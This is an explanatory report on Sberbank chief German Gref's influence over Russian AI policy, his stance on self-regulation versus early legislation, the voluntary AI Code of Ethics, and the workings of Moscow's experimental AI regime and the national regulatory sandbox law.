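# German Gref on AI regulation, self-regulation and experimental legal regimes

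## Who is German Gref, and what say does Gref have over Russia's AI rules?

German Gref is the chief executive of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is state-controlled and one of the country's main developers of artificial intelligence (AI). He was minister of economic development from 2000 to 2007 and has run the bank since. When he took over, Sberbank was known for rigid, Soviet-era bureaucracy, and many Russians credit his spending on technology with making it efficient, according to *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Petrella, Miller and Cooper, 2021), a study of how state-owned firms came to lead the country's AI planning. In September 2020 the bank removed the word "bank" from its logo, and it now goes by Sber.

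Gref cannot issue rules on AI himself, but he influences those issued by President Vladimir Putin, the government and parliament. Sberbank works on documents that they later approve, and Gref has regular access to the people who approve them.

### What Sberbank does with AI

Sberbank uses AI to run the bank and also builds AI products for others. In a speech to the Public Administration Congress in February 2026, Gref said that AI makes 99.9% of the bank's decisions about individuals and an average of 75% of those about companies, leaving out two products. He said a decision about a company now takes five to seven minutes, and losses from risk are 60% lower than when people did the work. "We are moving toward eliminating people from all processes," he added, according to Interfax's *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026). These are Gref's own figures, and the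 share of decisions is a loose measure because it counts a small overdraft the same as a mortgage.

The best known of the products is GigaChat, a family of large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and write) and the chatbot that runs on them. The economist Aleksei Kiselev, who helped organise a Sberbank conference session on technology in 2016, classes GigaChat among niche products for the home market, particularly the state sector, in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026). Sberbank also makes voice assistants and robots. In November 2026, Gref brought one of the robots, named Green, on stage in front of Putin and the president of Kazakhstan, as Теляшев (2026) reported for the state broadcaster's news site in *Греф представил робота Сбера на конференции AI Journey*.

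Gref put Sberbank's AI investment at just over 100 billion roubles in 2024 and 150 billion in 2025, and planned 350 billion for 2026, almost all of it for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. He conceded that generative AI was not yet paying off, but expected AI as a whole to bring in 1.4 trillion roubles for 2024 and 2025, according to Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025). A year later the business news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ) gave a total of about 1.5 trillion roubles for the last three years in *Сбербанк за три года заработал 1,5 триллиона рублей на ИИ, заявил Греф* (2026). The two totals are hard to reconcile unless the bank changed how it counts, so they are safer to treat as rough magnitudes than as exact figures. Sberbank's strategy for 2027 to 2029 emphasises AI, but the bank did not disclose how much it will invest,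 according to the newspaper Kommersant (Коммерсантъ) in *Сбербанк потратится на ИИ в необъявленных объемах* (2026).

### Writing the 2019 strategy

Gref's influence on policy began with documents that Sberbank drafted for the government. In early 2019 the government was assigning state-owned companies to write "roadmaps", plans with budgets attached, for a list of digital technologies. The defence conglomerate Rostec got 5G, the nuclear corporation Rosatom got quantum computing, and Sberbank got AI. *Sneak Preview* (Bendett, 2019), an account of the first draft of the national AI strategy, reports that Putin ordered this separate strategy in February and told Sberbank in May to put it together. The internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group and the oil company Gazprom Neft reportedly contributed. Putin approved the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence, which runs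 to 2030, on 10 October 2019. Sberbank then also prepared the AI federal project, the spending programme for carrying out the strategy, which the government adopted in August 2020.

Petrella and colleagues give two reasons why the state asked a bank to do this: the Kremlin saw Sberbank as proof that technology could make an old state organisation efficient, and it trusted Sberbank, whereas Yandex, the country's largest technology company, had been in open conflict with the authorities. They also conjecture that some officials may have wanted to avoid leaving AI investment to the military and the security services alone.

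Most of the strategy concerns research, data, hardware and training. The last of its six main objectives is to create "an integrated system for regulating the social relations" that arise from AI, as translated in *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), published by the Georgetown research centre CSET. Anyone carrying out the strategy must also follow its principles. AI must not be used to harm people intentionally, its workings should be intelligible, and Russia should rely mainly on its own technology. The draft sent to Putin in the summer of 2019 also called for legal and ethical rules, including rules to divide responsibility for damage among the owners of AI systems, their developers and data suppliers.

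So the bank's draft did foresee laws, at least on liability, but it is unclear how much of this was Gref's personal view. *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, names him as "one of the driving forces behind the strategy". But several companies contributed to the text and Putin's office had the final say, so although the strategy is good evidence of Sberbank's standing, it is weak evidence of Gref's own views on regulation.

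Later funding also gives some indication of that standing. The AI federal project was due to receive 90.5 billion roubles of federal funds through 2024, but this had been cut to 29.4 billion by the time the government approved the project during the pandemic. Sberbank plans to invest about twelve times the approved amount in AI in 2026 alone, before allowing for inflation.

### From co-chair to commission member

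Sberbank's drafting work soon led to a more formal role for Gref. The Ministry of Economic Development became the government's main body for AI policy. It announced an AI subcommittee co-chaired by Gref and the minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, in a notice that CSET translated as *Development of Artificial Intelligence*. It is unusual for the head of a company to share the chair with the responsible minister, and the role is the nearest Gref has come since 2007 to holding a government post on AI. As late as March 2023, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, named Gref first when describing the group that handles AI development in Russia, TASS reported in *AI's growth unstoppable, needs regulation*.

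In November 2019 Gref also announced a lobby, the AI-Russia Alliance, which brought Sberbank together with Yandex, Mail.ru Group, Gazprom Neft, the telecoms company MTS and the state-backed Russian Direct Investment Fund. Gref said its purpose was to pool knowledge and help carry out the national strategy, while the Carnegie Endowment said it was to lobby for simpler procedures for introducing AI. A year later, Petrella and colleagues found little visible cooperation among the members, but credited the alliance with one success in lobbying for regulatory sandboxes, which are temporary regimes in which companies may test a technology under relaxed rules.

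In 2026 Putin and the government rearranged the whole structure. On 26 February Putin set up a presidential commission on AI development, and Gref is a member but not a co-chair. The founding co-chairs were Dmitry Grigorenko, then a deputy prime minister, and Maxim Oreshkin, Putin's deputy chief of staff. The other members named in Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) include the defence minister, the director of the FSB security service and the ministers of finance, economic development and digital development. The commission coordinates the AI work of federal agencies, the central bank and the regions. It also analyses "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinates the response to them, so its remit includes regulation.

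A week later the prime minister approved the members of a new government subcommittee on AI, headed by Grigorenko. The subcommittee handles day-to-day coordination, while the presidential commission acts as the overall headquarters. The law firm KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026) lists the members as ministers, the governor of the Moscow region, and representatives of other ministries, the FSB and the Moscow city government, and Gref is not on the list.

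On paper, Gref has less authority than when he was co-chair with Reshetnikov. He now sits among ministers and security chiefs who outrank him in any dispute over the rules. But he is the only serving company head Meduza names on the commission (the other member from the industry, Tigran Khudaverdyan, is a former Yandex executive), which may give him considerable influence when the other members need to know how a rule would affect developers. Gref was also at the Kremlin for Putin's meeting on AI on 10 April 2026. Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) reports that the message there was that regulation should stimulate innovation and not hinder it, but does not attribute that message to Gref.

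### The AI Journey stage

Once a year Gref has the president's attention in public. AI Journey is Sberbank's own conference, and Putin usually speaks at it. Before the 2024 session Gref and Oreshkin walked him round an exhibition that included a GigaChat stand, as the Kremlin recorded in President of Russia's *AI Journey international conference* (2024). In November 2026 the Russians in the hall included Oreshkin, Reshetnikov, the digital development minister and the mayor of Moscow, according to ПРАЙМ's *Путин выступил на конференции Сбера по искусственному интеллекту* (2026). (The same report calls Grigorenko a former deputy prime minister, so the leadership of the new AI bodies may already have changed.)

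The conference matters because it leads to presidential orders. Two months after the 2022 event, Putin signed a list of instructions to the government, Президент РФ's *Перечень поручений по итогам конференции "Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта"* (2023). In the first item, he told ministers to make the use of modern technologies, including AI, compulsory for businesses that receive federal subsidies by 15 April 2023. This rule suits a company that sells AI, though the list does not show who asked for it. In his November 2025 speech, Putin ordered the government and his own administration to create a headquarters for the AI industry, according to KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025). The presidential commission followed three months later.

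Despite this access, Putin has disagreed with Gref in public. At the 2025 conference, Putin asked whether Sberbank would invest in satellites, and Gref answered that AI, "an extremely expensive toy", left little room for anything else. Gref added that the bank had used an AI system to identify inefficient employees and was cutting their jobs. Putin corrected him: "There are no inefficient employees, only employees you have managed poorly." The Moscow Times reported the exchange in *Sberbank Using AI to Cut 20% of Staff by End of 2025* (2025).

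### The choices a state has

The rules Gref has a say in can take several forms. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application, and the applicant thinks the decision was wrong.

Parliament could pass a binding law requiring the bank to explain the refusal or have a person review it, and a regulator or court could penalise a bank that did neither. The European Union's AI Act is such a law. A state can also start with a framework law, which sets definitions and general principles and leaves the detail to later decrees. Binding law gives the applicant the strongest protection, but it is slow to amend, and lawmakers who act early may write rules for a technology that soon changes.

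Soft law consists of codes, principles and recommendations that guide conduct but are not legally binding. A central bank might advise lenders to explain automated refusals, and most would probably listen because it supervises them. The Bank of Russia has taken roughly this approach. After consulting the market, it concluded in May 2026 that "soft regulation" would be one of the key areas of AI development in finance (Bank of Russia, *AI in finance*, 2026). Sberbank is the largest institution this approach covers.

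Under self-regulation, companies write the rules and enforce them among themselves, without legal penalties. Banks, for example, could agree on a standard for automated lending and expel or embarrass a member that ignored it. They know their own systems better than any ministry does and can revise a standard in weeks, but an applicant who is refused a loan has nobody outside the industry to appeal to. Self-regulation and soft law overlap in practice. The AI Code of Ethics, which Russian companies began signing in 2021, is voluntary and has features of both.

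An experimental legal regime, commonly known internationally as a "regulatory sandbox", by contrast loosens existing law. For a limited time, and usually in a limited place, the state lets named participants do what general law forbids or does not foresee. Our bank might get permission to train its lending software on data it could not otherwise use, while officials watch the results and decide whether to change the law for everyone. Russia tried this with AI in Moscow from July 2020 and has allowed such regimes nationwide since January 2021. They can show lawmakers how a technology behaves before the law is changed for everyone. They also give participants a head start over competitors, and the people whose data or safety is at stake may lose some protection during the trial.

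Sberbank has a direct interest in which of these Russia picks, so Gref has a conflict of interest when he advises the state on rules that would bind his own company. For instance, a legal duty to have a person review automated refusals would be a heavy burden for a bank where AI makes 99.9% of the decisions about individuals. The 2019 AI roadmap had raised a similar problem over money. The February 2020 version came to 244 billion roubles, of which Sberbank offered to provide 112 billion, so the bank wasn't simply seeking state money. But almost 55 billion was for AI in Sberbank's own business, and it counted towards the national total. Petrella and colleagues judged that the bank would probably have made such investments anyway.

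## Why does Gref favour self-regulation over early laws on AI?

Gref's preference for self-regulation is partly inferred. In the statements quoted below, which run from November 2019 to December 2026, he tells developers to act responsibly, praises companies for signing a voluntary code and leaves each company to decide how far to trust its AI. He does not argue outright in any of them that companies should regulate themselves in place of the state, or that a law on AI would come too early. Others, including a Sberbank deputy, the head of the central bank and the heads of two rival banks, have argued openly against early law or strict limits. Their position would suit Sberbank, since so much of its business runs on AI, but this does not show that Gref shares it.

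### What Gref has said about rules

When Sberbank and its partners launched the AI-Russia Alliance at AI Journey in November 2019, Gref talked about spreading AI rather than controlling it. In a statement carried by the investment site investinregions.ru, he said the alliance would expand the use of AI "in the activities of companies and the state as a whole".

By 2021 Gref was also saying that AI "brings risks" like any other technology, according to EWDN's *Sber adopts artificial intelligence ethics principles*. He said this when Sberbank adopted its own ethics principles, before Russia had a national AI code, and he presented the principles as the way to address those risks.

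Gref moderated the discussion that Putin joined at AI Journey in November 2021, according to the venue, WTC Moscow (2021). At the same conference, Bjørn Berge, deputy secretary general of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, took a firmer line on law than Gref does in any of these statements. He said that effective regulation means "harmonised rules between countries, effective legal protection, and an oversight mechanism". He also welcomed Sberbank into the Council's cooperation framework with internet companies, according to the Council of Europe's *Bjørn Berge at AI Journey 2021 conference in Moscow* (2021). So the bank was willing to work with an organisation that wanted binding rules, though joining did not commit it to supporting them. The Council expelled Russia four months later, after the invasion of Ukraine.

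Closing a session at AI Journey on 11 December 2024, Gref told an audience that included Putin and ministers that the risks of AI "must be acknowledged". He said all developers, above all the large corporations behind the most capable models, should "adopt a responsible approach". He gave the example of fraudsters using AI to get at people's money through messaging apps, and said "it is our duty to create systems that render this impossible", according to the transcript from the President of Russia. He placed this duty on developers and did not ask the government or parliament for anything.

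Gref then opened the signing of a memorandum that founded an international alliance of national AI associations. Associations from 15 countries had agreed to it, and he said they would address the risks of AI together. The new alliance applied the Russian alliance's model on a larger scale, with industry bodies doing a job that Berge had wanted states to do by treaty or law.

But Gref doesn't object to every state rule. Earlier in the same session he praised the health ministry's close attention to medical AI and said that Russian products were receiving a type of certificate that some countries did not yet issue. Certification is binding regulation, and the state introduced it early, but Gref valued it because it let doctors and researchers experiment with the products. A developer has good reason to like a rule that opens hospitals to its software, and may feel differently about one that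 lets a patient or borrower challenge the software's results.

Gref came closest to endorsing self-regulation on 23 September 2026 at GigaConf, a technology conference. He was discussing AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The agency ПРАЙМ paraphrased him as saying that each company should decide for itself how far to trust AI, by weighing its own risks. The remark concerns how companies use AI, not what the law should be, but it does leave the decision to the company rather than a regulator.

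Over these seven years Gref has gone from hardly mentioning the risks of AI to describing his own alarm about them, but his view of who should deal with them has hardly changed.

### The case against early law

Gref's colleagues and fellow bankers broadly argue that AI changes faster than parliament can legislate, and that nobody yet understands the risks well enough to write good rules. They also argue that a country that restricts AI early will fall behind, and that developers know better than officials what needs controlling. They conclude that the state should wait and let companies set their own standards in the meantime.

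Few people dispute that law is slow. The Russian economists Yelin, Usova and Loginov (2026) put this first among the difficulties of regulating AI in *The Concept of a Self-Regulatory Organization in the Field of AI*. Gref also gave evidence for it at AI Journey on 26 November 2026, when he said that progress had sped up two to three times during the year, according to РИА Новости's *Греф отметил прогресс в развитии ИИ в 2026 году* (2026). He did not say that lawmakers should therefore hold back, so the premise is only partly his.

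If the technology changes every few months, a detailed statute is a bad idea, but a framework law could still work, because the government can rewrite its decrees quickly. Opposing early laws also requires some account of when laws would be appropriate. Dmitry Grigorenko, then deputy prime minister, offered one in October 2026. He said that any technology is "born" outside regulation and that the question of rules comes up once it is in mass use, as the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported in *Григоренко: Необходимо создать международное регулирование ИИ* (2026). By that test, the time for rules has come. Grigorenko had said in July that AI was already part of everyday life, and by Gref's figures it makes nearly all of Sberbank's decisions about individual customers.

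The clearest claim that nobody understands the risks comes from Elvira Nabiullina, the head of the central bank. At a congress of the Association of Banks of Russia in May 2026, she called overregulation the main risk in AI at present. She said that if the state began to restrict AI in detail, based on risks that she thought not everyone understood, "everything will just come to a standstill here". Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026) also quotes two bank chiefs who agreed with her. Andrei Kostin of the state bank VTB wanted "maximally liberal legislation". Vladimir Verkhoshinsky of Alfa Bank said that regulation was unnecessary at this stage and, professionally speaking, impossible.

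Of the three, only Verkhoshinsky ruled out regulation for now. Nabiullina accepted a law that defined terms and encouraged Russian models, and Kostin accepted a permissive one. Parliament did not take Verkhoshinsky's advice, and the main provisions of the 2026 AI law took effect on 1 September, as Rossiyskaya Gazeta noted in *Закон для нейросети* (2026). Yuliya Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University, is more cautious about legislation than Nabiullina. In *Принципы разработки технологий искусственного интеллекта и их правовое закрепление в России и за рубежом*, an article on principles for AI development, she considers it premature to put even general principles for regulating AI into law while the technology is growing so fast. Her view is useful support for the argument because she has no bank to defend.

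Gref has admitted to this kind of uncertainty, recalling in October 2026 that about two years earlier he had not known which human functions AI would take over, or where the limit lay. But he was talking about what would be left for people to do, which no statute could answer. Other risks are much better known. Yelin and colleagues cite an incident database that recorded 126 AI failures in 2021. Of these, 72 concerned the technology's reliability, including 29 with tragic consequences for users. Lenders, too, have long experience of software that wrongly turns people down. The argument that too little is known to legislate is therefore fairly strong for AI agents, whose abilities change from one year to the next, but weak for automated loan refusals. Even for agents, it doesn't rule out every law. A duty to report serious failures would restrict very little and help officials learn about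 risks they don't yet understand.

In December 2024, Gref's deputy, Alexander Vedyakhin, said that "as soon as bans appear, we may start losing the race in artificial intelligence", according to Brussels Signal (2024). He added that people in Russia were "not punished for experimenting" and that the longer this lasted, the better the country's chances. Putin had made a similar point at AI Journey in 2023, with Gref beside him, when he said that trying to ban AI was impossible, as The Express Tribune reported. Both men were arguing against bans, which are the easiest kind of rule to argue against. Most proposals for regulating AI would require explanations, tests or human review, and a separate argument is needed to show that these would make a country fall behind.

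Gref's own account of why Russia trails makes that argument harder to sustain. In June 2026 he put Russia among the top five countries in AI, six to eight months behind China, and attributed the gap mainly to a lack of computing capacity, according to CEOInterviews' *Herman Gref on AI military applications*. Light rules might stop the gap from widening, but they would not supply chips. If Gref is right about the cause, Russia could have no AI law at all and still be behind. Kostin complained at the bankers' congress that "Chinese letters" still appeared whatever Russian developers did, apparently because some Russian products are built on Chinese models. Lighter regulation would do little to solve that problem either.

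The Russian government has used the same race as a reason to legislate. In July 2026 Grigorenko told state television that competition in AI was now between countries rather than companies, and that Russia needed legal rules to support its own developers (Вести, *Григоренко рассказал, зачем нужно нормативно-правовое регулирование в сфере ИИ*, 2026). Whether a law helps or harms in the race therefore depends on its content. A law that subsidised or favoured domestic models, for example, would benefit Sberbank.

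The premise closest to Gref's own words is that developers know best what to control, given his September remark about each company weighing its risks. Yelin and colleagues partly agree, saying that regulators often lack the expertise to assess AI. A bank's better knowledge of its own software doesn't settle the matter, though, because the bank and its customers stand to lose different things. If the software refuses a loan to a sound applicant, the bank loses some interest income, while the applicant may lose a home or a business. A bank that weighs only its own risks could reasonably accept an error rate that its customers would not.

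Putin has shown some sympathy for this objection. At the 2024 conference, Aakash Guglani, an Indian policy specialist, argued that society, not a few technology companies, should decide how AI is used in children's education. Putin interrupted to say that he completely agreed and that the work should not go to large corporations. Gref, whose bank was showing its education products at the event, answered that AI would never replace teachers but did not address the point about corporations.

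### How the AI Code of Ethics works

The AI Code of Ethics, which sets out basic norms for businesses that develop and introduce AI, is the main Russian example of self-regulation. A group of large companies signed it in late October 2021 at a Moscow forum on AI ethics, and eight more joined soon afterwards at AI Journey. According to Коммерсантъ (2021), only three companies, including Sberbank and Yandex, had such rules before then. Sberbank therefore already had rules written to suit itself when the national code appeared, a head start its customers lacked.

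Gref said that by December 2024 the AI-Russia Alliance had more than 800 member companies and all of them had signed the code, a large number for a three-year-old scheme. He gave no figures for how many signatories had been checked or had broken the code, and he did not say what had happened to those that broke it. A company loses little by signing if nobody inspects it afterwards, so the signatures are some evidence that the industry accepts the principles but very little that it follows them.

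Sberbank's own principles give a better idea of how compliance works inside a company. They are mandatory for every member of the Sber group. An in-house body takes requests from staff, examines the risks of using AI in the bank's operations and assesses the consequences with the group's risk committee. It also monitors how well the group is adopting the principles and what the public thinks of them, according to EWDN. An employee who ignores the principles can presumably get into trouble, but the bank itself writes the rules, investigates cases and decides what follows.

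In July 2025 the central bank sent financial institutions a code for using AI, separate from the 2021 code. Its five principles are human-centricity, fairness, transparency, security and responsible risk management. Customers should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to refuse, and institutions should regularly check the quality of their systems, according to the Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025). The code is advisory, though it comes from the lenders' own supervisor.

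An obvious objection to such codes is that, without penalties, they bind only the willing. Companies that already test their systems and answer complaints will sign and carry on as before, while a careless company can stay out, or sign and change nothing. In Gref's example of fraud, the criminals who empty people's accounts have signed nothing and can use any model they can get, including foreign ones whose developers have never heard of the Russian code. A code can at best persuade Russian developers to make their own products harder to misuse.

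Defenders of self-regulation can reply that a public promise has some force of its own. A bank that signs a code gives journalists, customers and rivals a standard to hold it to, and it may behave better to avoid embarrassment. This seems most plausible where customers can see the fault and move elsewhere. An applicant rejected by software usually sees neither the reason nor how other applicants fared, and so has no evidence to embarrass the bank with.

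Yelin and colleagues have a stronger reply. They propose self-regulatory organisations for AI that every operator would have to join, from large companies to self-employed developers. Their model is Russian finance, which had 16 such organisations in July 2025, for insurers, currency dealers and others. In their view, these have taken work off the state and settled disputes before they reached court. The industry would still supply the expertise, and careless operators could no longer stay out. But the state would have to pass a law to make them join, so the proposal gives up the idea that companies can do without binding law. The economists themselves present their proposal as a supplement to state regulation. Gref's alliance, which has 800 members, would be an obvious starting point for such an organisation, but its membership is voluntary.

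### The warnings of 2026

In 2026 Gref warned about the dangers of AI more often and more sharply than before. That would have been a natural time to call for binding rules if he had come to want them.

Gref expressed his doubts about agents in the same GigaConf speech as his remark about each company judging for itself. A year earlier, he said, agents had been at best 55% accurate and nobody could seriously discuss giving them complex work. They had since become reliable at carrying out tasks, but whether to trust them with complex ones was still "a big question". ПРАЙМ's headline describes Gref as calling such trust premature, which is stronger than the words it quotes. He thought large models already surpassed the best experts in finance, but needed more work before the bank could use them as dependably as the ordinary systems it had built over decades.

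In February he had sounded much bolder, telling the Public Administration Congress that he could see no function in banking that AI would be unable to perform autonomously in five years' time, according to Interfax. The two remarks are compatible, since the February one is a forecast and the other concerns the present. They also suggest that much of the bank's automated decision-making may still rest on the older systems, though Gref did not say so. In June he had said that people set goals, make decisions and take responsibility for the results while agents do more of the work, according to a paraphrase by a small news site, www1.ru (2026). A legislator could turn that into a rule that a named person must answer for what an agent does, but Gref presented it as a change in how managers work.

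On 23 October 2026, at a conference of Sberbank's corporate university, Gref called the speed of AI's development "probably one of the biggest challenges". He said he had been alarmed about two years earlier because "the tool that we invented" was starting to act as a subject in its own right. That alarm had passed, but new ones had appeared, ПРАЙМ reported. At the same event he played down the danger, saying that however frightening AI seemed, it was still "a baby" that learned only from what people had written and did not share human feelings, according to РИА Новости. He did not turn these concerns into a proposal. By 4 December he was calling AI the main tool for raising productivity in a cooling economy, as RBC reported in *Греф назвал главный инструмент против охлаждения экономики* (2026), which gives him a strong reason not to slow its development.

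Gref gave his gravest warning, about war, at Sberbank's business breakfast during the St Petersburg economic forum in June 2026. He spoke of a "huge risk" that someone would try to use AI to gain a decisive lead in military technology. He said this must not happen under any circumstances and compared the moment to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. This was the closest he came to calling for a prohibition, but he did not say who should impose it or how.

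He can raise the matter in private on the presidential AI commission, and he may have argued there for limits that he has not called for on stage. Self-regulation would be no use against this danger, because governments decide whether to build such weapons and only agreements between governments could restrain them. The argument about the race also makes such agreements harder to reach, because if early limits would make a country lose its place in AI, every government can use that as a reason not to limit its own army first.

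## How did Moscow's experimental AI regime work, and what did it achieve?

In 2019, Russian law kept AI developers from using much of the data they wanted, and self-regulation could not exempt them from it. The Moscow AI law opened up some of this data by allowing registered companies, from July 2020 to July 2025, to use anonymised records of the city's residents without asking for their consent. Parliament later widened this access, but there is little public evidence of what companies built with it. The sandbox law, which extended the idea to the whole country, has a clearer record, nearly all of it in driverless transport.

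### The talks with Sberbank

In August 2019 federal and city officials were discussing a five-year AI programme for Moscow and had brought Sberbank into the talks, according to RUSSOFT's *Moscow might emerge as Russia's "hothouse" for AI* (2019). Participants would get lighter rules and anonymised data for work on transport, medical diagnosis, municipal call centres and face recognition. EWDN's *Moscow city aims to launch experimental platform for AI technologies* adds that they would get favourable tax treatment. Both reports draw on the newspaper Kommersant, but RUSSOFT describes the authorities inviting the bank, while EWDN describes the bank discussing the project with the authorities, so it is unclear whose idea it was. It could easily have come from either side, since Sberbank was also drafting the national AI strategy that summer.

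Gref's role is harder to establish than the bank's. EWDN lists five people for a planned coordination council: a deputy head of Putin's administration, a presidential aide, a deputy prime minister, the mayor of Moscow and Gref, the only company head. Neither report quotes Gref on the project. *Experimental legal regime in order to create the necessary conditions* cites the city decree that approved the council's formal regulation on 3 December 2020, five months into the experiment. It is unclear whether Gref ever took a seat.

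Sberbank already knew the limits of a sandbox with no law behind it. The Bank of Russia had opened one for financial technology in 2018, and the first project approved there was Sberbank's, a service that let corporate clients manage transactions in branches remotely. *"Regulatory Sandboxes" in Russia* (2020), an article in the *Digital Law Journal*, explains that participants could only model a new service and try to convince the regulator that it was safe. They could not test it on real customers, because no statute allowed the central bank to suspend ordinary rules.

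In February 2020, two members of parliament, Alexander Zhukov and Irina Belykh, introduced a bill to create the Moscow regime, according to Interfax's *Moscow may serve as AI testing ground* (2020). Gowling WLG's *Moscou : nouveau cadre juridique expérimental pour les entreprises d'IA en démarrage* reports that the bill had wide support among Russian technology companies. It became law on 24 April. The new law amended the federal law on personal data to deal with legal access to data, which RUSSOFT had described as the unsolved problem in the 2019 talks.

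### What the Moscow law allowed

The law defined AI as a set of technologies that imitate human cognitive functions, including learning and making decisions without a preset algorithm. Clifford Chance's *Moscow Acts as Test-bed for Russian AI Regulation* (2020) translates a further requirement as results "at least comparable" with those of human intellectual work. The definition covered image recognition, speech, language and automated decisions. Read literally, it excluded any system that performs worse than people, although such systems may need supervision most.

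Companies and individual entrepreneurs could apply to join a public register kept by the city if they were registered in Moscow and developed, introduced or sold AI or products based on it. Their directors could not have outstanding convictions for economic or more serious crimes, as the lawyers Bankovskiy, Shurmina and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental AI regime to be introduced in Moscow*. Sberbank has its head office in Moscow, so it could presumably have applied, but it is unclear whether it did.

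The city government was to write most of the detailed rules, so technology lawyer Maxim Ali called the law a framework in Maxima Legal's *Maxim Ali has commented on an experimental law for artificial intelligence*. The city also kept the register, set the conditions for using AI, signed the data agreements and hoped to use the resulting products in its own services. The coordination council was to monitor the experiment and advise the federal government on whether to change Russian law, but the city also adopted the regulation governing the council, in coordination with the federal government.

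The main benefit for companies was that, after signing an agreement with the city, they could process anonymised personal data, including health data, without the consent of the people concerned. A company had to store the data in Moscow, could not pass them to anyone outside the experiment, and had to destroy them if it left. The city was also to decide when and how the owners of street and video cameras could hand over images.

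### An example: software that reads lung scans

Suppose a start-up wants to train software to find tumours on lung scans from Moscow hospitals. It first checks that it is registered in the city and that its directors have no disqualifying convictions, then applies to join the register. Once the city accepts the application, the start-up signs a data agreement setting out how it may process the scans.

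The start-up then receives scans without patients' names and can begin training at once. Under the ordinary rules, it might first have had to ask thousands of patients for consent, including some who had moved away or died. The start-up must keep the scans on servers in Moscow and cannot send them to a specialist in Novosibirsk who is not part of the experiment. If it leaves the register, it must delete them. Lawyers' summaries of the law mention the data but not the software trained on them, so the start-up could perhaps keep a working product after deleting the scans.

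Before selling the software for diagnosis, the start-up would also need to register it as a medical product, for which the federal health-care regulator has up to 50 working days, not counting clinical tests, according to *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025). All three work for Sberbank, so their article is evidence of how the bank's specialists see the rules, but not of Gref's own views. They write that, as a further reward, AI products with a proven benefit would become compulsory in Moscow and spread to other regions. That would be worth far more to a small company than the data, and its competitors would have good reason to ask how the city had measured the benefit.

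Moscow ran a large experiment with computer vision in radiology. Belikova's *Experimental Legal Framework of Artificial Intelligence in Russia* cites a 376-page monograph on its first stage. The experiment shows that the city's scans could be used for such work, but it is unclear whether the experiment depended on the AI law.

### Extending the idea to the whole country

Putin signed the sandbox law on 31 July 2020, a month after the Moscow experiment began, so parliament could not have learned much from the experiment before passing the law. The law's main goal was to speed up the development and adoption of new digital products, according to CNA (2020), an American research organisation.

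Driverless taxis show why a developer might want such a law. Russian taxi drivers need a daily medical check and a particular licence, and a driverless taxi can meet neither requirement. Officials could ban it for that reason, but they cannot write sensible rules for it until someone has tested it. A sandbox lets them waive the medical check for a few companies and add other duties, such as insurance or constant remote monitoring.

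A company, an entrepreneur or a public body can propose a regime by submitting a draft programme, which the relevant authorities and a business organisation must approve. The regional government must also agree if the regime covers a single region. The federal government then makes the final decision, or the Bank of Russia does if the proposal concerns financial markets. Under the original law, a regime could last three years, with one possible extension of a year, and other companies could apply to join it, according to Debevoise's *Russia Adopts Law on Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020).

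The authorities must monitor each regime and report on whether its special rules should apply to everyone. They can expel a participant for more than two violations in a year, or more than one major violation. The government can also end a regime early if unexpected risks to life, health or human rights appear. As written, these rules are stricter than the self-regulation that Gref seems to prefer, since officials outside the company decide whether the trial continues.

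Critics worried most about how officials would choose among proposals. The *Digital Law Journal* article, which examined the draft before it became law, found no criteria for accepting or rejecting them. Officials also did not have to publish their reasons, so a rejected company would have little to challenge in court. The article warned of corruption, and that established companies could use the business organisation's role to hold back competitors. An earlier draft had required an opinion from the antimonopoly service, but the government removed that requirement.

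Sberbank was well placed in such a system. Russia's economic development ministry circulated a proposal from Sber Automotive Technologies, the group's driverless-vehicle company, and several partners to carry passengers and freight in driverless vehicles in a number of regions. The government approved a regime matching that description in December 2022. The minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, had co-chaired the AI subcommittee with Gref. Nothing suggests that this influenced the decision, but published criteria would have made such influence easier to rule out.

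### Who answers for harm

A regime can set aside a federal law only where that law permits it. Parliament therefore had to amend several other laws in July 2021 before companies could test driverless taxis, heavy cargo drones and some kinds of telemedicine. According to *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* (Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko, 2025), one amendment exempted AI-assisted health care within a regime from requirements for an ethics committee and an expert council.

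People whom the technology might injure gained stronger protection three and a half years after the health-care exemption, when participants came under a general duty to insure. After AI Journey in November 2021, Putin told the government to work out how to identify who was responsible for harm caused by AI in these regimes and to develop a common approach to insurance. He raised liability again after the 2023 conference. Parliament passed the amendments in July 2024, and participants have had to insure against damage to other people's life, health or property since 5 January 2025, according to Garant's *Procedure for the work of the commission for reviewing cases of harm* (2025).

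The same amendments require a commission to investigate when AI used in a regime causes harm. If a driverless lorry hits a car, for example, the cause might be the software, a faulty sensor or a remote operator's mistake. The injured driver has little chance of finding out alone, since the companies hold the records. The commission examines the circumstances and issues an opinion on who was responsible. This is an improvement for victims, but it applies only to experimental regimes, so a customer wrongly refused a loan by a bank's ordinary lending software gets no such investigation.

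### What the experiments produced

There are almost no figures for Moscow. Neznamov and colleagues describe the experiment's purpose in their 2025 article but do not give the number of participants, projects or finished products. It is unclear whether the coordination council ever sent the government its proposals for changing Russian law. An official evaluation of the five years may exist, but none has come to light, and without one nobody outside the city government can tell whether access to the data led to better products or whether developers would have built the same ones anyway.

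The sandbox law has produced more visible results. By 2025 the country had 16 regimes, and Buryaga and colleagues count 13 that concern unmanned vehicles. Under one of them, Yandex could run cars with a test driver in parts of Moscow, the university town of Innopolis and the Sirius territory on the Black Sea. It could also run cars with nobody inside, under remote supervision, in Innopolis and at the Skolkovo innovation centre. The government approved this regime in March 2022, more than a year after the law took effect.

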